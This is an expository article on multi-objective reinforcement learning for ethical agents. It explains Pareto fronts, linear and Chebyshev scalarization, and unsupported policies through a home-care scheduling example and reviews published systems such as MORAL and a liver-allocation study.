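# Whether Pareto-based ethical agents avoid scalarizing moral objectives

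## Moral objectives as a vector: policies, Pareto fronts and scalarization

In standard reinforcement learning, a program called an agent receives a single number, the reward, after each action and learns to make the total as large as it can. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces that number with a list, one entry for each objective. Some designers of ethical agents have adopted it so that welfare, fairness and other moral considerations can be scored separately. They can then compare ways of acting without first deciding how much fairness a unit of welfare is worth. A way of acting is ruled out only if some alternative does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Those that remain form the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

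The more common procedure, scalarization, merges the scores into a single number, usually by a weighted sum. Designers who use Pareto fronts hope to avoid or at least delay that step. But an agent can follow only one policy at a time, so something has to choose the policy, and that choice may bring the trade-off back.

### An agent that schedules care visits

Suppose an agent schedules home-care visits for a service with too few nurses. Each week it decides which patients get a visit. Its welfare score measures the total health benefit of the visits, regardless of who receives it. Its fairness score measures how evenly the visits reach patients across the district, including those who live an hour's drive away. The scores conflict because a nurse who stays in town sees more patients in a day. *Dynamics of Equity, Efficiency, and Efficacy in Home Health Care* (2021) describes efficiency and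 equity as generally competing goals.

Similar systems exist. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, describe SAHELI, which the Indian health charity ARMMAN began using in April 2022 to choose which pregnant women and new mothers get a phone call from a health worker. The calls are scarce and are meant to keep women listening to automated health messages. The model assigns each woman a reward of 1 for each week she listens and 0 for each week she does not. The reward does not measure how evenly the calls are spread across groups of women. *Dynamic Home Care Routing and Scheduling with Uncertain Number of Visits* (2024), which models a single nurse's schedule, lists a fairness measure as a future addition to remedy bias against distant locations.

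### From rewards to value vectors

The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process. It has the following parts:

- a set of states (here, each patient's condition and the time since the last visit);
- a set of actions (the possible visit lists for the week);
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
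- a reward for each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. It is deterministic if it never randomizes and stochastic if it may.

A multi-objective Markov decision process changes only the reward. In the formulation of Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, each step yields a vector **r** with one component per objective. The value vector of a policy π is the expected discounted sum of these vectors:

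**V**^π = E[ **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … | π ]

A policy's value vector contains a separate discounted sum of rewards for each objective. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a policy earns, on average, 1 point of welfare and 0.2 points of fairness every week. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … equals 10, the policy's value vector is (10, 2).

Let the care service have exactly four deterministic policies to choose from, with welfare written first:

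- A = (10, 2) sends nurses wherever an hour's work does the most good, which is mostly in town.
- B = (5, 5) reserves part of each week for outlying patients.
- C = (2, 10) gives every neighbourhood equal attention, at a heavy cost in travel.
- D = (4, 4) follows the same plan as B with worse routes, so that fewer visits take place.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

With only one objective, either two policies have equal values or the one with the higher value is better. With several objectives, each policy has a vector of values. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that these vectors order policies only partially, because one policy can be better on one objective and worse on another.

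Pareto dominance gives the comparisons that remain. A policy with value vector **V** dominates one with value vector **V**′ when Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective i and Vⱼ > V′ⱼ for at least one objective j. In the example, B dominates D because B scores 5 on both objectives and D scores 4. Dominance holds for no other pair. A beats B on welfare by 10 to 5 but loses on fairness by 2 to 5. B and C each score higher on one objective, as do A and C.

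The Pareto front is the set of policies that no available policy dominates, so here it consists of A, B and C. D is excluded only because B dominates it. Despite its high welfare, A does not dominate D, because D is fairer. If the service had never thought of B, D would be on the front.

The front also depends on whether the agent may randomize. A coin toss at the start between A and C would have the expected value vector (6, 6), which dominates B. Care settings can have good reasons to forbid this. Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to having their medicines chosen at random. The example therefore uses only its four deterministic policies.

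Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) define the Pareto front as a set of value vectors in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, whereas Roijers and colleagues define it as a set of policies. The definitions differ only when several policies share a value vector, and no two of the four policies do.

### Scalarization

A scalarization function f turns a value vector into a single number and thereby ranks all the policies, ties included. Its simplest form is linear:

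**w**·**V** = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

The weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add to 1. Nonlinear functions are possible too, such as one that scores a policy by the objective on which it performs worst.

| Policy | Welfare, fairness | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 2 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 2 |
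| D | 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A heavy weight on welfare ranks A first, a heavy weight on fairness ranks C first, and ranking by the minimum puts B first. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also compare the weighted sum with the minimum, for cases where each objective is one person's utility. They call the sum utilitarian and the minimum egalitarian, and argue that the sum may sacrifice some users for overall efficiency while the minimum often leads to inefficient results.

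B scores higher than D in all three columns. It does so under every strictly increasing scalarization, meaning one in which a gain on one objective with no loss on the others always raises the score. A linear scalarization is strictly increasing if every weight is above zero. The minimum is not strictly increasing, since (5, 6) and (5, 5) both score 5.

Linear weights are popular largely because a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so a designer can apply the weights to each week's reward and give the agent an ordinary single-objective problem. This doesn't work when the score is the minimum across objectives. Suppose the rewards are (1, 0) one week and (0, 1) the next, with no discounting. The totals are (1, 1), with a minimum of 1, but the minimum in each week is 0, so the weekly minimums add up to 0. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Deschamps, Chaput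 and Matignon, 2024) gives the example of a delivery company that must not neglect either of two large clients. A truck that always acts the same way in the same place would serve only one of them. To serve both without randomizing, it has to take account of its past deliveries.

Weights also depend on units. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, note that moral objectives typically lack a common cardinal scale, which makes any composite reward sensitive to how each objective is measured. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 6.8 and C scores 5.2. If the service records fairness in units half as large, every fairness figure doubles, and the same weights give A 7.6 and C 9.2. C now ranks above A, although the outcomes for patients are the same. The front is still A, B and C, because dominance compares each objective only with itself.

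A designer who is sure that the right scalarization is linear, but does not know the weights, needs only a convex coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of linear weights. Here A and C form such a set, because one of them scores at least 6 whatever the weights, while B always scores 5. B is therefore an unsupported policy, meaning that it is on the front but is not best for any choice of linear weights.

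### Methods that return one policy and methods that return a set

Single-policy methods produce one policy that balances the objectives, and *TREX* (2026) observes that they most often do so by reducing the problem to a scalar one. Multi-policy methods produce a set of policies with different trade-offs. Hayes and colleagues recommend a single-policy method when the user's utility function is fully known and unlikely to change, and a multi-policy method when it is unknown or may change.

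Roijers and colleagues divide a multi-policy method into three phases: planning or learning, selection, and execution. They illustrate the selection phase with a public transport system that has to limit both travel times and pollution. In one version, the price of pollution credits changes from day to day, so the operator computes a set of policies once and uses the current price to choose which one to run. In another, a more efficient train line would spoil a beautiful view, and nobody can quantify the loss, so the people in charge inspect the alternatives and pick one by judgement.

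A multi-policy method can represent a range of policies with a single neural network instead of storing each one separately. Kubo and colleagues train a network that takes a list of preferences as an extra input and varies its behavior with them.

### Three things an agent might avoid

The claim that a Pareto-based agent avoids scalarization is ambiguous, because weights can be applied before training, when selecting a policy, or when describing what the agent has done.

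A designer who fixes weights before training might set the care agent's weights at 0.7 for welfare and 0.3 for fairness from the start. Multi-policy methods avoid fixing weights in advance, though many use weights throughout training. Siddique and colleagues sample weights from the whole range of possible preferences as their agent learns, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes scalarization as a common way to search for the front. Used this way, weights help the designer find A and C without yet ranking one above the other.

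After training, the service still needs a policy to run. A manager who picks one by entering weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is scalarizing at that point, but a committee that looks at the three value vectors and votes for B has written down no weights. Roijers and colleagues maintain that scalarization occurs even then, though it may be "implicit and hidden" in the user's thinking. They state this as the premise of their approach, so it cannot by itself show that the committee had a utility function. Dominance cannot settle the choice either, because none of A, B and C dominates another. Ghasemi and Crowley call selecting a policy from the Pareto set "fundamentally underdetermined", and Deschamps and colleagues find that most methods leave the decision to the end user.

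An observer who knows the four policies and sees the agent carry out A can infer that A was the best available policy for anyone who gave welfare a weight of at least 0.5. This range is the set of implied weights of the choice, and it exists whether or not anyone had weights in mind. *Promptable Behaviors* (2023) uses a similar inference to estimate a person's weights from a demonstration, assuming that human preferences are linear in the objectives. An agent that carries out B has no implied weights, but its choice is still consistent with maximizing a nonlinear function of the objectives, such as their minimum.

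Avoiding scalarization at one of these points does not guarantee avoiding it at the others. If the manager runs A only because it comes first in the alphabet, nobody has fixed weights before training or at selection, but the agent behaves exactly like one trained with a welfare weight of 0.7. The question about Pareto-based ethical agents is therefore which kinds of scalarization they avoid, and whether avoiding them matters morally.

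### Origins of the approach

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, applied multi-objective methods to keeping AI beneficial to humanity. They observed that ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI all require decisions that consider several potentially conflicting factors. They showed that these proposals can be expressed as utility functions, but that the usual practice of maximizing expected utility doesn't support such decisions well enough. They instead proposed vector utilities with a nonlinear rule for selecting actions, which avoids a weighted sum but still specifies how to choose. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, later defended vector-valued rewards against the hypothesis that a single scalar reward is enough to produce intelligence. *Multi-objective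 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea to language models, describing a method that trades off 19 objectives in a model's output, including honesty and safety. In 2025, Ghasemi and Crowley still considered it an open question whether an ethical agent can avoid reducing all its guidance to one scalar reward. They suggested that if it cannot, the cause may be a structural limitation of standard reinforcement learning.

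## What keeping a Pareto front postpones and what it has already decided

A designer has to know the weights to train an agent on a weighted sum. Advocates of computing a Pareto front instead start from cases where nobody knows the weights yet or people disagree about them. They also argue that people judge real options better than abstract exchange rates, and that a stored set of policies can serve new weights without new training. These arguments concern how to weigh a given list of scores, but somebody has to draw up the list and define the scores before any front exists.

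### Unknown weights and disputed weights

The two versions of the public transport example illustrate what Roijers and colleagues call the unknown weights and decision support scenarios. In the first, prices supply the weights before the agent acts. In the second, nobody can ever write down the weights, or perhaps even the form of the scalarization function. They consider this difficulty especially clear when the designer is a committee or a legislature whose members want different things.

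An algorithm has to return a set of policies in both scenarios, but the sets can differ in size. Suppose a health authority announces each January how much it will pay the care service per point of welfare and per point of fairness. The service needs only the convex coverage set, A and C, because either A or C beats B whatever the prices. The argument for keeping B depends on the decision support scenario, where a committee may want B for reasons that no weighted sum expresses. Roijers and colleagues criticize work that simply assumes the Pareto front is the solution. They argue that the right set depends on what the designer knows about the scalarization function and on whether the agent may randomize.

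Moral weights look more like the committee's problem than the transport operator's, since no market will reveal how much fairness should count. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that people cannot be expected to specify an AI system's priorities correctly at the first attempt, because even moral philosophers disagree and priorities change. The paper responds to *Reward is Enough*, in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended the scalar-reward hypothesis. They accepted that problems can have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them and that multi-objective methods are solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a vector of length one.

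They also ask who should choose the combination. Most engineers who build a system are not ethicists or lawyers, and they may not be responsible for how it is used. In a self-driving car, for example, the planning software typically scores each possible path on safety, comfort, progress and other objectives, then picks the one with the best weighted sum. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), nobody claims that these weights express a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk. A front would at least let someone else make that judgement. This argument about who has the authority to decide would hold even if the engineers' weights were good.

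### Judging alternatives instead of exchange rates

Roijers and colleagues consider the objection that weights are always available in principle. For example, one could put a price on the view that the train line spoils by measuring how far house prices fall. They reply that setting weights means weighing hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing from actual alternatives. They add that decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences.

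For the care service, a committee could be asked the hypothetical question of how many points of welfare one point of fairness is worth, or the concrete question of whether to move from A to B, which lowers welfare by 5 points and raises fairness by 3. It can answer yes to the concrete question without committing itself to the same rate for every other trade-off.

The benefit is smaller if the committee sees only value vectors. A member who does not know what 3 points of fairness mean for a patient an hour's drive away is still comparing abstractions. Roijers and colleagues base the claim on established practice in decision analysis, not on an experiment with ethical agents. The claim is most plausible when each option is described by what would happen, such as which patients would wait and for how long.

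### Changing the trade-off after training

An agent that has learned from one scalar reward has no basis for adapting when that reward changes significantly. As Vamplew and colleagues explain, a multi-policy agent learns about every component of its reward vector, regardless of the component's current weight, so it can switch to a new trade-off almost immediately. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes Harland and colleagues' 2023 agent, which learns a Pareto set of policies and observes a person's reaction after each action. When it detects displeasure, it apologizes, updates its model of the person's preferences and selects a different policy.

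Vamplew and colleagues build this flexibility into a cycle of review and adjustment. An overseer examines what the agent did and corrects whatever went wrong:

- If the trade-off was bad, the overseer selects another policy, and the agent needs no retraining.
- If the agent misjudged how well its policies would score, it may need more training.
- If the review reveals an objective that nobody had listed, the designers may have to change the system itself.

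Only a change of trade-off is easy, then, and only when there is time to make it. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and production. The system can try to reach a responsible person or shut down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system must act at once on some trade-off already in place, and people can review the decision only afterwards.

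### Rescaling an objective

The Pareto front does not depend on the units of the scores, as we saw when the fairness scores doubled. This advantage does not depend on anyone's psychology, and it matters even to a designer who tries to stay neutral by giving both objectives equal weight. Suppose the care service multiplies all its fairness scores by 10, perhaps because it now reports them out of 100.

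| Policy | Original scores | Equal weights | Fairness × 10 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 6 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5, 50 | 27.5 |
| C | 2, 10 | 6 | 2, 100 | 51 |
| D | 4, 4 | 4 | 4, 40 | 22 |

On the original scores, A and C tie for first place. After the change, C is far ahead and A comes last, behind even D, although the front is still A, B and C. To recover the old ranking, the designer would have to lower the weight on fairness to 1/11 and raise the weight on welfare to 10/11. What "equal weights" means therefore depends on the units chosen for each score.

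The front also stays the same when the distances between scores change but not their order. If the service replaces the fairness scores 2, 4, 5 and 10 with the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, each policy still dominates the same others. So a designer who can say which of two policies is fairer, but not by how much, can still compute a front.

This holds only for changes to the final totals. Suppose one policy earns 3 points of fairness in each of two weeks, and another earns 7 in the first week and none in the second. Without discounting, the totals are 6 and 7. If the service takes the square root of each week's score before adding, the totals become about 3.5 and 2.6, and the order reverses. So the rule for scoring a single week affects which policies reach the front.

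### What is settled before any front exists

The list of objectives comes first. B dominates D because D's routes are worse, but there might be a reason for those routes. Perhaps D sends the same nurse to each patient every time, which means more driving. The service could add continuity of care as a third objective, with these scores:

| Policy | Welfare | Fairness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
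| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 |

D now has the highest score on continuity, so no policy dominates it, and all four are on the front. If the service had listed welfare alone, only A would be on it. When no two policies have the same value vector, adding an objective can add policies to the front but cannot remove any, and dropping one can remove policies but cannot add any. Whoever writes the list of objectives can therefore exclude a policy by leaving an objective out, without stating a weight.

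*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* therefore requires the objectives to cover every aspect of the problem that any stakeholder considers relevant, and there could be many. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values lists ten values, whereas most work on multi-objective learning considers two to four objectives, partly because using more takes more computation.

Discounting can decide whether a policy is on the front at all. In a variant of the example, D scores nothing on either objective for the first four weeks, while the nurses learn the roads, and then 0.61 points a week on each. B scores a steady 0.5 a week on each. With a discount factor of 0.9, B totals 5 on each objective and D about 4, so B dominates D. With a factor of 0.99, D dominates B, totalling about 58.6 on each objective against B's 50. The choice between 0.9 and 0.99 is a judgement about how much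 weight to give later patients, and it takes effect before anyone sees a front.

The welfare score also combines the interests of different people. Suppose one schedule gives two patients benefits of 1 and 9, and another gives them 4 each. The first schedule has the higher total, 10 to 8. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative to summing, the generalized Gini function, which sorts people from worst off to best off and gives the worse off larger weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the second schedule scores higher, 4 to 3.4. A designer who sums benefits across patients has already scalarized across people, even if welfare and fairness then stay separate. Giving each person their own objective would avoid this but make the value vector very long.

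### Where published ethical agents make the trade-off

Several published systems use multi-objective methods for ethical behavior, and they settle the trade-off at different stages. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) settles it first and then computes weights that enforce it. In the paper's test case, an agent on its way to a destination finds garbage blocking the path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or carry it to a bin. The agent earns 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step before it arrives. A separate ethical score gives −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. Each of three policies is best for some range of linear weights. In the table, the weight on the agent's own goal is fixed at 1.

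| Policy | Own goal | Ethical score | Range of ethical weights where it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the risk of hitting | 4.67 | −0.5 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Regimented: never hits, but does not always use the bin | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 7 and above |

The researchers defined ethical behavior in advance as breaking no norm and acting as praiseworthily as possible. They then looked for the smallest ethical weight w that makes such behavior the only optimum. This requires 0.59 + 0.24w to exceed 1.43 + 0.12w, so w must be above 7. With a weight of 7.1, an ordinary single-objective algorithm learned to use the bin.

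The threshold of 7 depends on the sizes of the penalty and the praise and on the discount factor, so it does not measure how much civility matters. If the designers had doubled the penalty and the praise, the threshold would have been 3.5. With a discount factor of 0.7, a point of praise earned four steps into the walk is worth only 0.7⁴, or 0.24, at the start. The moral trade-off is in the definition of ethical behavior, and the weight is a way to produce that behavior.

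*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several values in strict order of priority. In its example, a simulated car puts safety first, then comfort, then reaching its destination. The algorithm computes the policies that are best for some set of positive linear weights, which gives 14 policies here, and picks the one that ranks highest on safety, using the lower values only to break ties. It then finds weights that make this policy optimal: 1 for reaching the destination, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety has the highest priority but the smallest weight, so weights can be a poor guide to priorities. If society reorders its values, the designer can keep the 14 policies and repeat only the selection and the calculation of weights.

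Vamplew and colleagues named strict priority orderings as a kind of utility that a scalar value cannot represent. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that in any finite problem, some set of positive weights selects the policy that such an ordering puts first. The two results are compatible because the weights only have to work for that problem, whereas no single formula reproduces the ordering over every conceivable value vector.

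In other systems, people's answers determine the weights. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations, then keeps a probability distribution over linear weights on those rewards. During training, a judge says which of two episodes is better, for a series of pairs. Each answer shifts probability towards the weights that would explain it, and the agent trains on the average weights. In one test, the agent had to rescue six people from a burning room and spend time at a fire extinguisher. After 25 comparisons, it saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 time steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved almost as many people, 5.62, but spent only about 12 steps there.

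In MORAL, a single judge settles the trade-off while the agent is still learning, and training produces one policy rather than a front. The demonstrations also limit how far the judge can steer the agent. In another test, both demonstrators avoided breaking vases, and the agent still learned to break fewer even though the judge always preferred the episode with more broken vases. This protects against a malicious judge as long as all the demonstrators behaved well, but it also means that the outcome was fixed when the demonstrators were chosen. The judges in these experiments were simulated. When random answers replaced a tenth of the judge's replies, the agent matched the intended priorities much less closely.

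The most recent of these systems learns from many people at once. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, ask each member of a simulated society which episode in a pair better serves a particular value and which one the member prefers overall. The algorithm uses the answers to learn one set of value scores for the whole society. It then sorts members into groups with similar priorities and learns linear weights and a policy for each group.

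This approach assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much importance they give it. Even in a simulated driving task, the shared score learned for comfort disagreed with members' own judgements in about a quarter of comparisons. The task contained 14 different sets of priorities, which the algorithm compressed into four to six groups. The algorithm sets each group's trade-off from its members' pooled answers and returns a policy for each group, leaving the choice between groups open. A personal assistant can follow the policy for its user's group, but a care service with one schedule for the whole district would still have to choose between the groups.

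### A front for liver allocation

Researchers have computed a Pareto front for a real moral problem, the allocation of donated livers, and left the choice to others. A donated liver can go to a patient nearby or travel to a sicker one far away. Wider sharing makes access more equal between regions, but it adds transport time and can damage the organ. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues simulated seven families of allocation rules for the United States. They used waiting-list and organ-arrival records from 2010 and 2011 and averaged 20 runs of each simulation.

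One family of policies ranks most patients by a single formula: urgency minus λ times the distance to the donor hospital. The usual measure of urgency is the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score. If λ is 0.01 per mile, a patient 500 miles away loses 5 points and ranks level with a patient at the donor hospital whose MELD score is 5 points lower. If λ is zero, distance does not affect the formula's result.

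According to Wang, the study covered hundreds of such settings. For each, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how transplants were spread across levels of severity. They plotted the settings that no other setting dominated and left the choice among them to the policy community. Wang points out that fixing a rule's parameters already sets a trade-off, because the rule then produces a single ranking of patients whenever a liver arrives. The front leaves open which rule to adopt, but each rule on it already determines which patient gets a particular liver.

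The researchers' data and definitions also shaped the front. The simulations used waiting-list records, so the results leave out people who never reached a waiting list. *Current Burden of and Geographic Disparities in Liver Mortality* notes that more than 10% of Americans live in rural areas, while most transplant centers are in cities. The measure of urgency also mattered. Bertsimas and colleagues tested a machine-learned score that predicts a patient's risk of dying or leaving the waiting list within three months. Under the 11-district policy then in force, using this score instead of MELD prevented an average of 418 simulated deaths a year, a gain that a front restricted to MELD-based rules would have missed.

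The United States has since moved to acuity circles, one of the seven families, which prioritizes candidates by concentric circles around the donor hospital. For lungs, policymakers later set explicit weights. Valapour and colleagues report that the national transplant network ran several rounds of exercises to infer priorities from participants' choices. The network then assigned 15% of each candidate's score to "candidate biology" and 20% to "patient access". The score is still a weighted sum, but its weights came from people's choices rather than an engineer's initial guess.

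## Policies that no linear weighting selects

The lung network asked many people about their priorities before it set its weights. But even weights that everyone accepts may not select the policy people want. In the care example, no linear weights select B, the unsupported policy on the Pareto front.

### Why B never comes first

Let w be the weight on welfare, which leaves 1 − w for fairness. The weighted scores are then:

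- A: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w
- B: 5w + 5(1 − w) = 5
- C: 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

The scores of A and C always add up to 12, so the higher of the two is never below 6. B scores 5 whatever the weights, so it is always at least 1 point behind. The gap is smallest at w = 0.5, where A and C both score 6.

B would have to gain a point on each objective, reaching (6, 6), to tie with A and C under equal weights. At (6.5, 6.5), it would be the best policy for any welfare weight between about 0.44 and 0.56. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) notes that the literature contains several conflicting definitions of a supported solution. Here, a policy that ties for first place under some weights counts as supported.

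People can have good reasons to want an unsupported policy. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company with three possible sites. Two contain one mineral each, and the third contains both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no pair of mineral prices would make it the most profitable. A committee that votes for B may reason similarly about patients in town and patients an hour away.

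### Supporting lines

We can plot each policy as a point, with welfare on the horizontal axis and fairness on the vertical axis. For any fixed weights, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. To find the best policy for those weights, we slide the line away from the origin to the last position where it still touches a policy. The line in that position is called a supporting line.

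With equal weights, the supporting line passes through A and C, whose scores each add up to 12. B's scores add up to 10, so B lies on the inner side. More generally, a line through B has A on its outer side if the welfare weight is above 0.375, and C on its outer side if the weight is below 0.625. Every weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so no line through B is a supporting line.

A set of points is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of the four policies is the smallest convex set that contains them, which here is a triangle with corners A, C and D. *ParetoChat* (2026) explains that supported points on the front lie on the boundary of the convex hull. B lies inside the triangle, so it is not a supported point.

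*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper about engineering design, states the general theorem. It concerns the set containing all attainable value vectors and every vector that is worse than one of them. If this set is convex, every policy on the front is best for some linear weights. The care service does not meet this condition because the set lacks the point (6, 6), halfway between A and C. According to the paper, many applications do not meet it either.

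### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization, named after the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, scores a policy by how far it falls short of an ideal point. The ideal point lists the best available value for each objective separately, so usually no single policy reaches it. For the care service it is (10, 10), with the welfare of A and the fairness of C. The method multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps the largest result:

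max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the ideal value for objective i, and the policy with the lowest score wins.

| Policy | Welfare, fairness | Shortfalls from (10, 10) | Chebyshev score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 0, 8 | 4 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 2.5 |
| C | 2, 10 | 8, 0 | 4 |
| D | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 3 |

B wins for any welfare weight between 5/13 and 8/13 (about 0.38 to 0.62), including equal weights. A wins above that range and C wins below it.

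Chebyshev scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, can select any policy on any Pareto front if the weights are chosen suitably. Suppose the ideal point lies slightly beyond the best available value on each objective, so that every shortfall is positive. For a policy P on the front, weighting each objective in inverse proportion to P's shortfall on it makes P's weighted shortfalls all equal. Another policy can then match or beat P only if its shortfall is no larger than P's on every objective, which means that it either dominates P or has the same values. No policy dominates P, so none beats it, and only policies with the same values tie with it. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that Chebyshev scalarization covers the front in reinforcement learning, whether or not the agent may randomize. *Double Fairness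 Policy Learning* (2026), which seeks fairness in both decisions and their outcomes, gives an example with three policies on the front, where linear weights find only two and a variant of Chebyshev scalarization finds all three.

The basic formula can tie a policy with one that dominates it. If the service found a policy with scores (5, 6), its largest shortfall would be 5, the same as B's. Roijers and colleagues use a version that adds a tiny fraction of the total weighted shortfall, which breaks the tie in favor of the better policy. Kubo and colleagues use a smooth version in which every shortfall affects the score, so a gain on any objective improves it. According to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective learning, the smooth version performed most reliably when the front was highly non-convex.

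Chebyshev scalarization still depends on units. If the service doubles all its fairness scores, the ideal point becomes (10, 20), and equal weights now select C instead of B. The choice can also depend on a policy that the service does not adopt. Suppose the service discovers a policy with scores (16, 0), which moves the ideal point to (16, 10). With equal weights, A now scores 4, the new policy 5 and B 5.5, so the service would switch from B to A. A designer can prevent this by fixing the reference point in advance, but must then justify where to put it.

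### The 2008 result and its correction

In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) showed that scalarization, as researchers commonly practised it, has fundamental limits for finding Pareto-optimal policies. They argued that designers should build systems that approximate the whole Pareto front, and presented three test problems with known fronts.

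Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), responded to this limit by bringing Chebyshev scalarization into reinforcement learning. One of their tests was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine searches a grid for ten treasures. The more valuable treasures are farther away, so the agent has to trade value against time. The quickest route to each treasure is on the Pareto front, which is concave throughout. They measured hypervolume, here the area between the solutions found and a fixed, very poor reference point. Over 50 trials, the Chebyshev method averaged 938 and linear weights averaged 762.

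Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* that among stationary stochastic policies, every Pareto-efficient policy is best for some linear weights. These policies choose each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The result holds because their attainable value vectors form a convex set. It corrects the belief, held by many researchers, that the limit on linear weights applies even when an agent may randomize.

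One proof uses how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later occasions counting for less. A policy's value vector is the sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies. The frequencies only have to satisfy linear equations that balance how often the agent enters and leaves each state, so any weighted average of two valid sets of frequencies is also valid. A stationary policy can produce that average by taking each action in a state in proportion to its averaged frequency. Its value vector is the same average of the two original value vectors, so the set of value vectors contains the whole segment between them. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the convexity of these frequencies was already known from work on constrained decision processes.

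The correction leaves the limit in place for deterministic policies, and Qiu and colleagues confirm that linear weights can still miss some of them. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2008 limit for deterministic policies and cites the 2023 paper in a footnote on applications that can accept stochastic ones. Roijers and colleagues showed in 2013 that a convex coverage set is enough if the agent may pick one of several deterministic policies at random and then follow it. Lu and colleagues later showed that convexity also holds for policies that randomize at every step.

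The theorem therefore does not provide weights that select B. If the care service may randomize, mixtures of A and C fill the segment between them, and the even mixture dominates B, so B is no longer on the front. Without randomization, the theorem does not apply, and B stays on the front even though no weights select it.

### Why almost all weights lead to corners

Suppose the service is meant to follow A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3, for an average of (7.6, 4.4). This mixture is optimal only under equal linear weights, where it ties with A, C and every other mixture of the two. Raising the welfare weight to 0.51 selects A alone, and lowering it to 0.49 selects C alone.

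An example from Lu and colleagues shows the same pattern in a problem with two states and two actions. Whatever the agent does, it has a 50% chance of staying in its current state, and the discount factor is 0.5. Starting from the first state, the four deterministic policies have these value vectors:

| Value vector | Weights on the first objective for which it is best |
|---|---|
| (4, 8.5) | 0 to 1/6 |
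| (6.5, 8) | 1/6 to 1/2 |
| (12.5, 2) | 1/2 to 1 |
| (10, 2.5) | None |

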